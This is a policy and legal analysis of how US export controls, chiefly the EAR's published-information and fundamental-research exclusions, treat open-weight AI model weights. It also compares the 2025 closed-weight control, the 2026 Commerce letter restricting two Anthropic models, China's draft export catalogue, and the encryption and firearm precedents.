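# Open-weight AI models and the published-information exclusion in US export controls

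## How US export rules treat published information and research

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A company in the United States can post such a model for the whole world, including rivals, without an export licence, although it might need one to ship an advanced chip to some of the same people. The difference comes from two exclusions in US export rules, one for public technology and software and the other for the results of research meant for publication.

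The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology ("dual-use" means useful to both civilians and armed forces). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. The State Department licenses arms exports and the Treasury runs sanctions, each under its own statute (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

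The EAR can require a licence only for items that are "subject to the EAR". Under part 734 of the regulations, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these include by default all items in the United States, US-origin items anywhere and some foreign-made items. An item that is subject to the EAR needs a licence only if a further provision requires one, which may depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. The two exclusions take material outside the scope of the EAR, so a company that posts a model does not have to classify it or find a licence exception that fits.

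An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including sending a file abroad. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose, but visiting researchers on temporary visas usually are.

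Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. BIS described them in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A developer first designs an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns inputs into outputs. Training then adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. The architecture produces nonsense without trained weights. Anyone who has the trained weights and suitable hardware has the working model, and can copy it as easily as any other file. So far BIS has aimed its controls at developers who do not publish their weights, through ECCN 4E091, a control-list entry that it never enforced and has since removed, and through a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

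### The test for "published"

The published exclusion is in section 734.7 of the EAR, which appears as *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. To qualify under paragraph (a), technology or software must be unclassified, available to the public, and available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Unclassified means that no official has made it secret under the executive order on classification.

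Five routes to publication follow, introduced by "such as", which makes them examples and leaves room for others:

1. subscriptions open to any individual who wants the information;
2. libraries and other collections open to the public;
3. unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can generally attend;
4. public dissemination in any form, including posting on internet sites available to the public;
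5. submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of making it public if it is accepted.

AI developers rely almost entirely on the fourth route, which sets no minimum audience or time online. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the posting brief, and another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS reported these objections in the rule's preamble but kept the wording and confirmed that whatever meets the definition is outside the EAR.

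Before release, model weights on a company's servers in the United States are subject to the EAR like anything else there, but the company does not need to apply for a licence to publish them. BIS explained in its frequently asked questions on the revised definitions (2016) that the EAR do not cover technology that is already published or technology "made public by the transaction in question". On patents, BIS justified this kind of exclusion on the practical ground that no export control could restrict access to information that anyone can take from the public record and pass on.

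Paragraph (b) of section 734.7 makes an exception for certain encryption software, and paragraph (c) makes one for certain files used to make firearms. Neither exception is specific to AI models.

### Fundamental research

The fundamental-research exclusion originated in the Cold War. In 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was taking scientific knowledge from American universities, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189. Its policy was to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to control them through classification where secrecy was needed. BIS based its own definition of fundamental research on the directive, and in 2016 it shortened the wording without, in its view, changing the scope. It also rejected a comment that government-funded research can be restricted only by classification, maintaining that it can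 control unclassified technology too.

The current rule on fundamental research is section 734.8 of the EAR. Research in science, engineering or mathematics counts as fundamental if its results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly" among researchers, and if those doing the work have not agreed to limits meant to protect commercial secrets or national security. Technology or software that arises during or results from such research is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Intent depends mostly on whether they are free to publish without restriction.

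Research can still qualify as free to publish if it is reviewed first. A company may check a paper for patentable inventions, as long as this delays publication only temporarily. A sponsor may check that the paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. Federal laboratories may use their agency's own review system. But if a sponsor reviews the results to decide whether to keep them as trade secrets, the research no longer qualifies. BIS applies this rule even if the sponsor would need the researcher's cooperation to keep the results secret.

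Under Note 2 to paragraph (a), the most important provision for AI companies, research results become subject to the EAR once a researcher or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. According to BIS's guidance, this decision does not affect earlier exports, and it applies only to what the company withholds, so the rest of the project can stay outside the rules. The motive makes no difference under the guidance. If an investigator voluntarily leaves a method out of a paper because of security concerns, that method becomes subject to the EAR. A company that withholds a dangerous model out of caution therefore brings it under the rules, while a similar model posted by a less cautious rival stays outside them.

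### Applying the rules to model weights

Model weights don't fit neatly into the EAR's definition of either software or technology. The EAR define software, roughly, as programs, or sequences of instructions a computer can execute, and technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Weights are tables of numbers that contain no instructions, but a model cannot work without them. In its 2025 framework, BIS described AI models as "software programs" but put its control on weights among the technology entries of the control list.

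Whether weights count as technology or software makes no difference for a posted model, because the exclusions for published information and research both cover technology and software. BIS proposed in 2015 to limit the research exclusion, section 734.8, to technology, but dropped the limit after 32 commenters objected. Many of them pointed out that researchers may write their findings in computer language as well as in prose. The classification does matter for unpublished weights inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Giving weights to a foreign employee in California is therefore a deemed export if weights are technology, but not if they are closer to object code. BIS evidently treated them as technology in 2025, since it wrote an exemption from the deemed-export requirement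 for employees of companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Now that the control-list entry for weights is gone, nothing on the list expressly classifies them.

Nearly every open-weight model comes with a licence. Some licences forbid military use, limit large commercial users or require anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the same terms. A model may not count as published if such terms are "restrictions upon further dissemination". BIS has settled only part of this question, by saying that copyright protection is not such a restriction. A developer can therefore keep its copyright and require credit without losing the exclusion.

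Readings of the rule differ on whether all open-weight models count as published. The law firm WilmerHale, in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, wrote that many would, "depending on the terms of their license". *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats every open-weight model as published automatically, including Llama, the family that Meta releases under its own licence. WilmerHale's caution is better founded, because under the rule, whether something is published depends partly on whether people are free to pass it on. However, most of the restrictions in these licences concern how people use a model. A ban on using it for surveillance, for example, leaves users free to give copies to anyone, so on the rule's plain wording the ban should not affect whether the model counts as published.

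Read literally, the test excludes model weights released under a licence that forbids redistribution. The developer could respond that it is only exercising its copyright, which BIS has said does not count as a restriction, and that a printed book is published even if nobody may photocopy it. But a contractual promise not to share can bind a user more tightly than copyright does. BIS's guidance does not resolve the question for model weights.

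It is similarly unclear whether weights behind a gated download count as published. A form that anyone may complete resembles an open subscription, but vetting applicants by employer or nationality does not. BIS does, however, allow the organisers of an "open" conference to choose among applicants on scientific or technical competence. BIS also did not settle whether weights posted by a thief count as published. It agreed in the 2016 preamble that the definition does not appear to address posting by someone other than the rightful owner, and left such cases to other laws.

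BIS accepts that companies can do fundamental research. It presumes, subject to rebuttal, that work at accredited US universities qualifies, but states no such presumption for companies. A corporate laboratory that routinely publishes its models and methods has a good claim. One that sells access to its best models and gives away smaller ones has a weaker claim, because the definition depends on what researchers *ordinarily* do with results of that kind, and BIS has not explained how to apply that word to a company that releases some models and withholds others.

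Many developers test a finished model for safety before deciding whether to release it. None of the three permitted kinds of review covers such a test, unless the laboratory is a federal one. BIS gives the example of a researcher studying high-powered lasers in a corporate laboratory, whose results are subject to the EAR if the company's review is meant to let it withhold them. By that reasoning, weights remain subject to the EAR for as long as a bad test result could stop their release. They can qualify for the exclusion once the company has cleared them for release.

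### One model shared in five ways

Suppose that a US company trains a large language model and has to choose how to share it.

| What the company does | Are the weights subject to the EAR? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the weights under a permissive licence | No | Settled |
| Posts them under a licence that restricts use | Probably not | Unsettled, above all if the licence limits redistribution |
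| Sends them to a foreign partner under a confidentiality agreement | Yes | Settled |
| Keeps them and offers a hosted service | Yes, but ordinary use does not export them | Mostly settled |
| Gives them to a foreign colleague a week before release | No, if the work is fundamental research and the company has cleared it for release | Unsettled for commercial models |

A permissive licence lets anyone copy the model and pass it on, as the test requires. The company does not also have to release its training data or code. The Linux Foundation, in *The EAR and Open Source Software*, considers published binaries, the compiled form of a program that humans cannot easily read, to be outside the EAR just as published source code is, and weights posted on their own are in a comparable position. Adding a list of forbidden uses should not change the result, but a careful lawyer would check the redistribution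 clause first.

The confidentiality agreement removes the model from both exclusions because the public cannot get the model and the partner may not publish it. The company must then work out whether it needs a licence. Often it will not, because no control-list entry is specific to weights, so a requirement would have to come from another source, such as the destination, the partner's identity, the intended use or a letter from BIS to the company.

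Customers of a hosted service send in text and get text back, while the weights stay on the company's machines. Under BIS guidance, the EAR do not control services as such, with narrow exceptions, and access to controlled software or technology is a release only if it reveals the technology. When BIS controlled weights in 2025, it put no new restriction on access through applications and programming interfaces. If the company copies the weights to a data centre abroad, however, that transfer is an export.

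Section 734.8 matters in the week before release, when nothing is public yet. BIS considered nearly the same situation in its laser example. If the researcher has already cleared the company's review, is free to publish everything and intends to do so, the information is not subject to the EAR and the researcher may share it with a visiting colleague from Vietnam. But it is unclear whether a commercial language model is the product of fundamental research. The company might instead rely on the fifth route in section 734.7(a), which covers material given to reviewers or to researchers doing fundamental research. That route depends on an intention to publish "if accepted for publication or presentation", which fits a journal article better than a company's own product launch. The company can avoid both questions by waiting until after the release to share the material.

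### What remains within the rules

The exclusions cover only information and software, so the chips on which a company trains or runs an open model remain subject to the EAR. When two commenters on the 2015 proposal asked for physical products of fundamental research to be excluded too, BIS refused, saying the reasons for the exclusion apply only to technology and software. Its guidance gives the example of a US and British university project on the Marburg virus, in which the researchers may share their methods and results freely but need a licence to send samples of the virus.

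Unpublished know-how also remains subject to the rules. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that openness should be judged for each component of an AI system, such as its data, source code, weights and human expertise, rather than for the system as a whole. Export law in effect already does this. A company that posts its weights but keeps its training methods secret has published only the weights. If one of its engineers explains those methods to a foreign competitor, the conversation may be an export of technology.

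Some activities of US persons are subject to the EAR even if the item involved is not. Section 734.5, *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR*, covers specified activities related to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and certain military-intelligence end uses and end users. The restrictions are in section 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. BIS stated in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) that they apply even when the assistance involves no item subject to the EAR, and traced the military-intelligence restrictions to a January 2021 amendment that followed ECRA. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner noted in *Don't Forget Expansion Under U.S. Export Controls of Restrictions on U.S. Persons* (2021) that the prohibited "support" includes transferring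 items that are not subject to the EAR, and listed China and Russia among the countries whose military-intelligence bodies are covered.

In May 2025 BIS applied these provisions to AI in a policy statement about training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of parties headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the support these provisions cover includes work under a contract, a service or employment. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* summarises one of the statement's examples, in which a US person helps to train such a model while knowing what it is for. An American engineer who fine-tunes a freely downloaded model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency may therefore need a licence,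 even though the agency could have downloaded the model without one. The knowledge condition fits help given to an identified user far better than it fits a public posting.

### The same exclusion in other countries' rules

The United States developed this boundary with other countries. It belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty states that agree on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use items to control, which each member implements through its own law. The General Technology Note to those lists exempts technology that is "in the public domain", along with basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain. Like the US test, Wassenaar's definition of "in the public domain" covers material available without restrictions on further dissemination, other than copyright.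 BIS described its 2016 wording as substantially the same as the definitions used by Wassenaar and by three other regimes, which cover nuclear supplies, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. The Linux Foundation points to a similar exclusion in European Union law.

The US and Wassenaar research exemptions match less closely. Wassenaar defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal, while the US exclusion also covers applied research if the results are ordinarily published. A company training a commercial model could hardly claim to be doing basic research in Wassenaar's sense. The case for leaving open weights uncontrolled therefore depends on their being public even more abroad than in the United States.

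## How controls on model weights have treated open models

Between January 2025 and October 2026, governments produced three measures aimed directly at exports of AI models. BIS added closed model weights to the US control list under ECCN 4E091. The Commerce Department later used a letter to restrict two Anthropic models. China's commerce and science ministries then proposed adding AI technologies to China's export control list. None of these measures covers weights that are already public, but they differ on hosted services and on what a developer must do before posting a new model.

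| | ECCN 4E091 (January 2025) | Letter to Anthropic (June 2026) | China's draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model from abroad | No new restriction | Licence required | Outside the controls |
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence above a threshold | Licence for two named models | Ban or licence for listed technology |
| Posting new open weights | No licence | Not at issue | Registration now, automatic licence later |
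| Weights already public | Outside the controls | Not at issue | Outside the controls |
| Status | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Consultation closed on 15 November 2026 |

### The closed-weight entry of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security created ECCN 4E091 in the 2025 framework usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips. The entry covered the parameters (chiefly the weights) of any model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, unless the developer had published them.

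BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for capability because models trained with more computation generally perform better. In the entry's worked example, training takes six operations per parameter for each item of data, two to process the item and four to adjust the weights. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion items, which for a language model are words or fragments of words.

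A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would presume denial for most destinations. A licence exception covered companies based in the United States or 18 allied destinations if they met security conditions. The control also applied to weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR, so a French company that trained a closed model on such chips could have needed a US licence to share it.

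BIS's legal reason for leaving open weights out, given in a note to the entry, was section 734.7, the exclusion for published information. Its policy reason, given in the preamble, was that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks for now. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Open weights allowed small research groups to study safety and defences against cyberattack, small companies to build products such as translation applications, and governments and independent researchers to examine the models for risks.

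The two reasons have different consequences for any later attempt at control. If section 734.7 excludes published weights, BIS would have to change that section before it could control them. But BIS wrote in the preamble that it was "not today imposing controls on open-weight models" and would keep monitoring the risks, which suggests it thought it could choose whether to control them.

### A threshold that rose with open models

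BIS also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best open model. It reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a closed model when a stronger open one was available. To find the limit, an exporter had to identify the most capable published model, judged on a combination of widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations needed no licence under the entry.

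Suppose that matching the best open model would take 3×10^26 operations. The control then covers a closed model trained with 4×10^26 operations but not one trained with 2×10^26, even though both are above the basic threshold. If someone publishes a model that would take 5×10^26 operations to match, the control no longer covers the larger closed model either.

The limit did not depend on how many operations the open model's developer used, so an inefficient training run would not have raised it. BIS also specified that the limit should not fall as training methods improved. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to do it. The open model did not have to be American, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed US companies' closed weights from control by releasing a strong enough open model.

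The entry had a separate rule for open models that a company trained further without publishing the result. Such a model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the first figure as 2×10^25, but the control-list entry is the operative text, and its two figures are consistent, since 25 per cent of 10^26 is 2.5×10^25. In the example above, where matching the best open model takes 3×10^26 operations, a company could add up to 7.5×10^25 operations to an open model without needing a licence for the result.

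Open models had a further advantage as sources of training data. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. The developer also had to count the operations spent training the other model, unless that model's weights were published.

BIS never enforced these provisions. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it was rescinding the framework. The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and removed it. That rule deals with chips and does not replace the control on weights.

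### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a rule. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to send either model abroad, to transfer it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States. According to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a report in Cyber Security News, the restriction on foreign persons covered the company's own non-citizen employees. The 2025 entry had exempted such employees.

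The letter came after an Amazon researcher reported that a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards might help people carry out cyberattacks, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

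On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick dropped the requirement for Mythos 5 when the recipients were organisations on an approved list or Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the limits on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

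The letter rested on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where an item might be diverted to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But it found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

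### Whether hosted access is an export

Fable 5 was a hosted service, so its users never received the weights. The licence requirement covered them only if answering a foreign user's prompt counts as exporting or releasing the model. When Lutnick eased the requirement, he evidently assumed that it does, since he wrote of letting trusted partners "access" Mythos 5 and did this by removing the licence requirement for exports to them.

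BIS had previously taken the opposite view. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In the 2025 framework, BIS presented access through applications and programming interfaces as a way for the rest of the world to keep using the best models. Congress also appears to have thought BIS lacked the power to control remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such use, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, interprets the bill as a response to that gap.

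Commerce's best argument concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on large numbers of another model's answers. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, access to the model gives away some of the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. An engineer can sometimes do this with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should bring access to an AI model under the rule when it does not do so for object code.

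Rozenshtein offers Commerce another argument, that an answer helping someone build a controlled cyber tool might itself meet the EAR's definition of technology. This avoids the question of whether technology is released, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only particular answers, whereas Commerce restricted the models as a whole. To defend a total ban on foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

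Existing law, on balance, therefore weighs against treating ordinary hosted use as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made a similar argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the requirement. Commerce has not disowned its approach. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

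### Whether a hosted model is "published"

The Harvard essay also suggests that section 734.7 gives Anthropic a "plausible out", because the section excludes software that has been widely disseminated. The section lists subscriptions open to anyone as a way to publish, and anyone could subscribe to Fable 5 at launch. But unlike journal subscribers, who receive the journal itself, Fable 5 subscribers receive only the model's answers. Because the public cannot obtain the weights or pass them on, the model does not qualify for the exclusion. A user who posts an answer online may publish that answer, but does not publish the model.

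The suggestion also conflicts with the essay's stronger argument, that Anthropic has released nothing to users because they never see the weights, architecture or source code. If that is right, Anthropic has published nothing either. Section 734.7 works better as a fallback if a court accepts that answering prompts releases the model's technology. Anthropic could then reply that it has released the technology to everyone, because the service is open to everyone. It would still have to show that subscribers were free to pass on what they received. The argument would be even weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic intended for government bodies and selected companies.

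### Why a letter could not readily reach posted weights

Anthropic could comply with the letter within hours because it controlled the servers that ran the models. A developer that has posted its weights can take down its own copy, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using and sharing it. Reddie makes the same practical point about the exemption in ECCN 4E091, arguing that nobody can contain worldwide distribution after publication.

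BIS also faces a legal obstacle, because section 744.22(b) lets it require a licence only for items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. A letter to the developer would not change that. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could replace company letters with a public control under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, but the exclusion for published information would apply to that category as well. BIS has a stronger legal basis for acting before the weights are published. Whether it could use a letter to stop a planned publication depends on the limits of its statute and on the First Amendment.

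The United States also has a voluntary review, set up by an executive order of June 2026, in which developers give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before launch. Kessler's remark about BIS's tools was a warning to companies that do not take part. Reports in August 2026 said that open-weight models were exempt from the review. If so, the government is giving up early access to the models that no one can withdraw after release.

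### China's draft catalogue

Chinese companies have published many of the most capable open-weight models, and observers have long wondered whether their government would stop them from doing so. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and also for security and control. In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance these goals. Reuters reported the same summer that Chinese officials had discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

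On 16 October 2026, Chinese ministries published Announcement No. 48 of 2026, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The draft would add 14 technologies to the banned list and 26 to the restricted list. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The draft mainly covers transfers of restricted technology from inside China to outside. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained at a briefing how this applies to models, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Offering the same model through a programming interface, app or website does not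 count. China thus proposes not to restrict the kind of access that the US Commerce Department restricted in June.

Under the draft, technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the controls. Releasing restricted AI technology as open source would be an export that needs a licence, but the licence would be automatic, and the ministry says companies could essentially export as soon as they file. Some technology would be banned from export outright. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the ban would cover large models trained on what China classifies as "core data". A company presumably could not post such a model, because the automatic licence would not apply to banned technology.

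The size of model that the draft would restrict is less clear. Social media posts mention thresholds of 2 trillion parameters or 10^26 training operations, but they conflict. Neither the Xinhua report nor AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives a figure. In answers republished in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry said that most of the listed technologies have specific technical parameters, so a numerical threshold is likely. The draft would restrict models of any size if they were trained on "important data", a category below core data. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they fall behind. This resembles the moving threshold in ECCN 4E091, except that officials would decide when to relax the control.

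One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until a final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and could now release models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The change was that the government now expected to be told about new transfers in advance.

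### Control before release

Neither the United States nor China has tried to recall weights that are already public, and neither has a practical way to do so. A control on open models therefore has to apply before or at release. China is introducing a mandatory check at that stage, although it promises to let most models through. The United States has no comparable requirement, because ECCN 4E091 is no longer in effect and the US review before release is voluntary.

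This matters to countries that depend on foreign models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend open weights as a hedge against another sudden loss of access like the one in June, but warn that this hedge is more vulnerable to political decisions than people commonly assume. A country can keep the models it has already downloaded but can't count on Washington or Beijing to allow future ones.

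## Whether the government could restrict the publication of weights

The published exclusion is a regulation, so BIS can amend it without a vote in Congress. Two exceptions in section 734.7 already keep certain encryption software and certain firearm files subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS could write a third exception for model weights, though developers would probably challenge it under the First Amendment.

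### The encryption exception

Section 734.7(b) covers published encryption software that falls under ECCN 5D002, the control-list entry for such software. The software remains subject to the EAR until the developer meets certain light conditions. For source code, the developer must at most email BIS and the National Security Agency the code's internet address or a copy of it.

BIS's guidance page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* describes this email as a condition for all public encryption source code. But since March 2021, the rule itself, section 742.15(b), has required the email only for "non-standard cryptography", meaning proprietary or unpublished methods.

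Object code is not subject to the EAR if the matching source code is public and meets the same conditions. A company that keeps its source code private can still give away a mass-market app, but it must first either apply to BIS for a classification or classify the app itself and file a report. Building on open-source encryption does not exempt a product, because BIS treats the product as a new item.

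Under BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, making controlled encryption software available online to people outside the United States counts as an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions. For some products, these include blocking the internet addresses of foreign governments and making each recipient confirm that the software is not for government use. A control on open weights would need a similar rule for when posting them counts as an export.

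### The firearm exception

The firearm exception came out of a long dispute over 3D-printed guns. In 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted files for printing a plastic pistol. The State Department, which then controlled these files as arms data, told the company to remove them, and the company sued. In 2018 the department settled and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states sued to stop it.

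The government was also planning to move most civilian firearms from the State Department's rules to the EAR. Under the EAR, gun files posted online would have counted as published, so nobody would have needed a licence to post them. BIS closed this gap by adding paragraph (c) to section 734.7. BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) states that the agency was protecting national security and foreign policy interests, and that "communication of ideas" about the files remained free.

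Paragraph (c) covers files that are "ready for insertion" into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism). In guidance quoted in a 2021 Federal Register notice, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles*, BIS interprets this to include even design files that software can convert to a machine-ready format with little or no further input, so anyone who wants to post such a file needs a licence first.

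In March 2020 a federal court in Washington State blocked the transfer of these files, which kept them under the State Department's stricter rules. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that order, and paragraph (c) took effect on 26 May 2021. The appeals court held that judges could not review the State Department's decision to give up control of the files. It did not decide whether requiring a licence to post them violates the First Amendment.

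The firearm exception is the closer precedent for restricting weights because it covers files that a machine can use directly and requires permission before they are posted, whereas the encryption exception requires at most a notice.

### What an exception for weights would need

Both existing exceptions refer to entries on the control list, and no entry now names weights. BIS would have to write an entry that does, because amending section 734.7 alone would make public weights subject to the EAR without requiring a licence for them. It would also have to amend section 734.8, or a laboratory could argue that its model was the result of fundamental research intended for publication. BIS could start with the definition in ECCN 4E091, the parameters of a trained model. But people who download open models often compress, merge or further train them, so BIS would have to decide when an altered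 copy counts as a new model.

The threshold in ECCN 4E091 rose with the best published model, so it would not work for open models. Every release that BIS licensed could raise the limit for the next, as could a strong release from China. A fixed number of training operations would avoid this, but it would miss models that reach dangerous abilities with less computation. BIS could instead base the threshold on dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, but someone would then have to test each model before the developer knew whether it needed a licence.

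In ordinary export licensing, officials weigh the destination and the recipient. Publicly posted weights are available to everyone, so officials could judge only the model itself, and the licence would in effect be a safety approval.

### Authority under ECRA

ECRA gives the Commerce Department broad power over exports of technology and software, and it exempts most BIS rules from the usual requirement to take public comments first. Section 4817 of title 50 adds a process for "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Agencies must jointly identify these technologies, take public comments, and consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would work. Commerce can then control the technologies by regulation or through interim controls, such as an "is informed"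 letter.

Commerce cited this interim power in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Under the present rules, it probably could not use such a letter to stop a company from posting weights. Such a letter could require a licence for sending unpublished weights to a foreign partner, but under BIS's guidance, technology is outside the EAR if the transaction itself makes it public. To restrict posting, BIS would first need to amend section 734.7.

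Whether ECRA would support such an amendment is open to dispute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) favours government approval of powerful models before release but concludes that this would need new legislation. It relies mainly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The proposed scheme is wider than an export rule because it also covers training and hosted access. A rule limited to posting weights would be closer to what BIS already does with encryption and gun files.

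A rule restricting the publication of weights would affect Americans as well as foreigners. In its 2020 firearms rule, BIS stated that it does not regulate transfers of gun-making software between US persons inside the country. A developer that was denied a licence to post weights could likewise offer them to verified US persons, but the model would no longer be open. Opponents could then argue that BIS was using its power over exports to decide which models Americans may download. A new statute would be a safer basis than ECRA for such a control.

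No exception could recall weights that people have already downloaded (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). BIS could try to declare older weights subject to the EAR again and order American hosting sites to stop distributing them, but copies abroad would still work. Models that foreign companies train and post outside the United States would also remain available. BIS could claim authority over those trained on US-controlled chips, as ECCN 4E091 did for closed models, but it would struggle to enforce this.

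### Bernstein and Junger

The nearest court precedents concern encryption source code, which needed an export licence in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that both were speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak.

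By the time of the appeal, the government had moved encryption from the State Department's rules to the EAR. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. It reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations, and it declined to decide whether object code is speech.

The Ninth Circuit panel's opinion in *Bernstein* has no legal force. The court withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case before a larger panel, which never ruled. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the case went back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) incorrectly reports that the case ended in a settlement, and Mark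 and Scher incorrectly write that the government withdrew the case.

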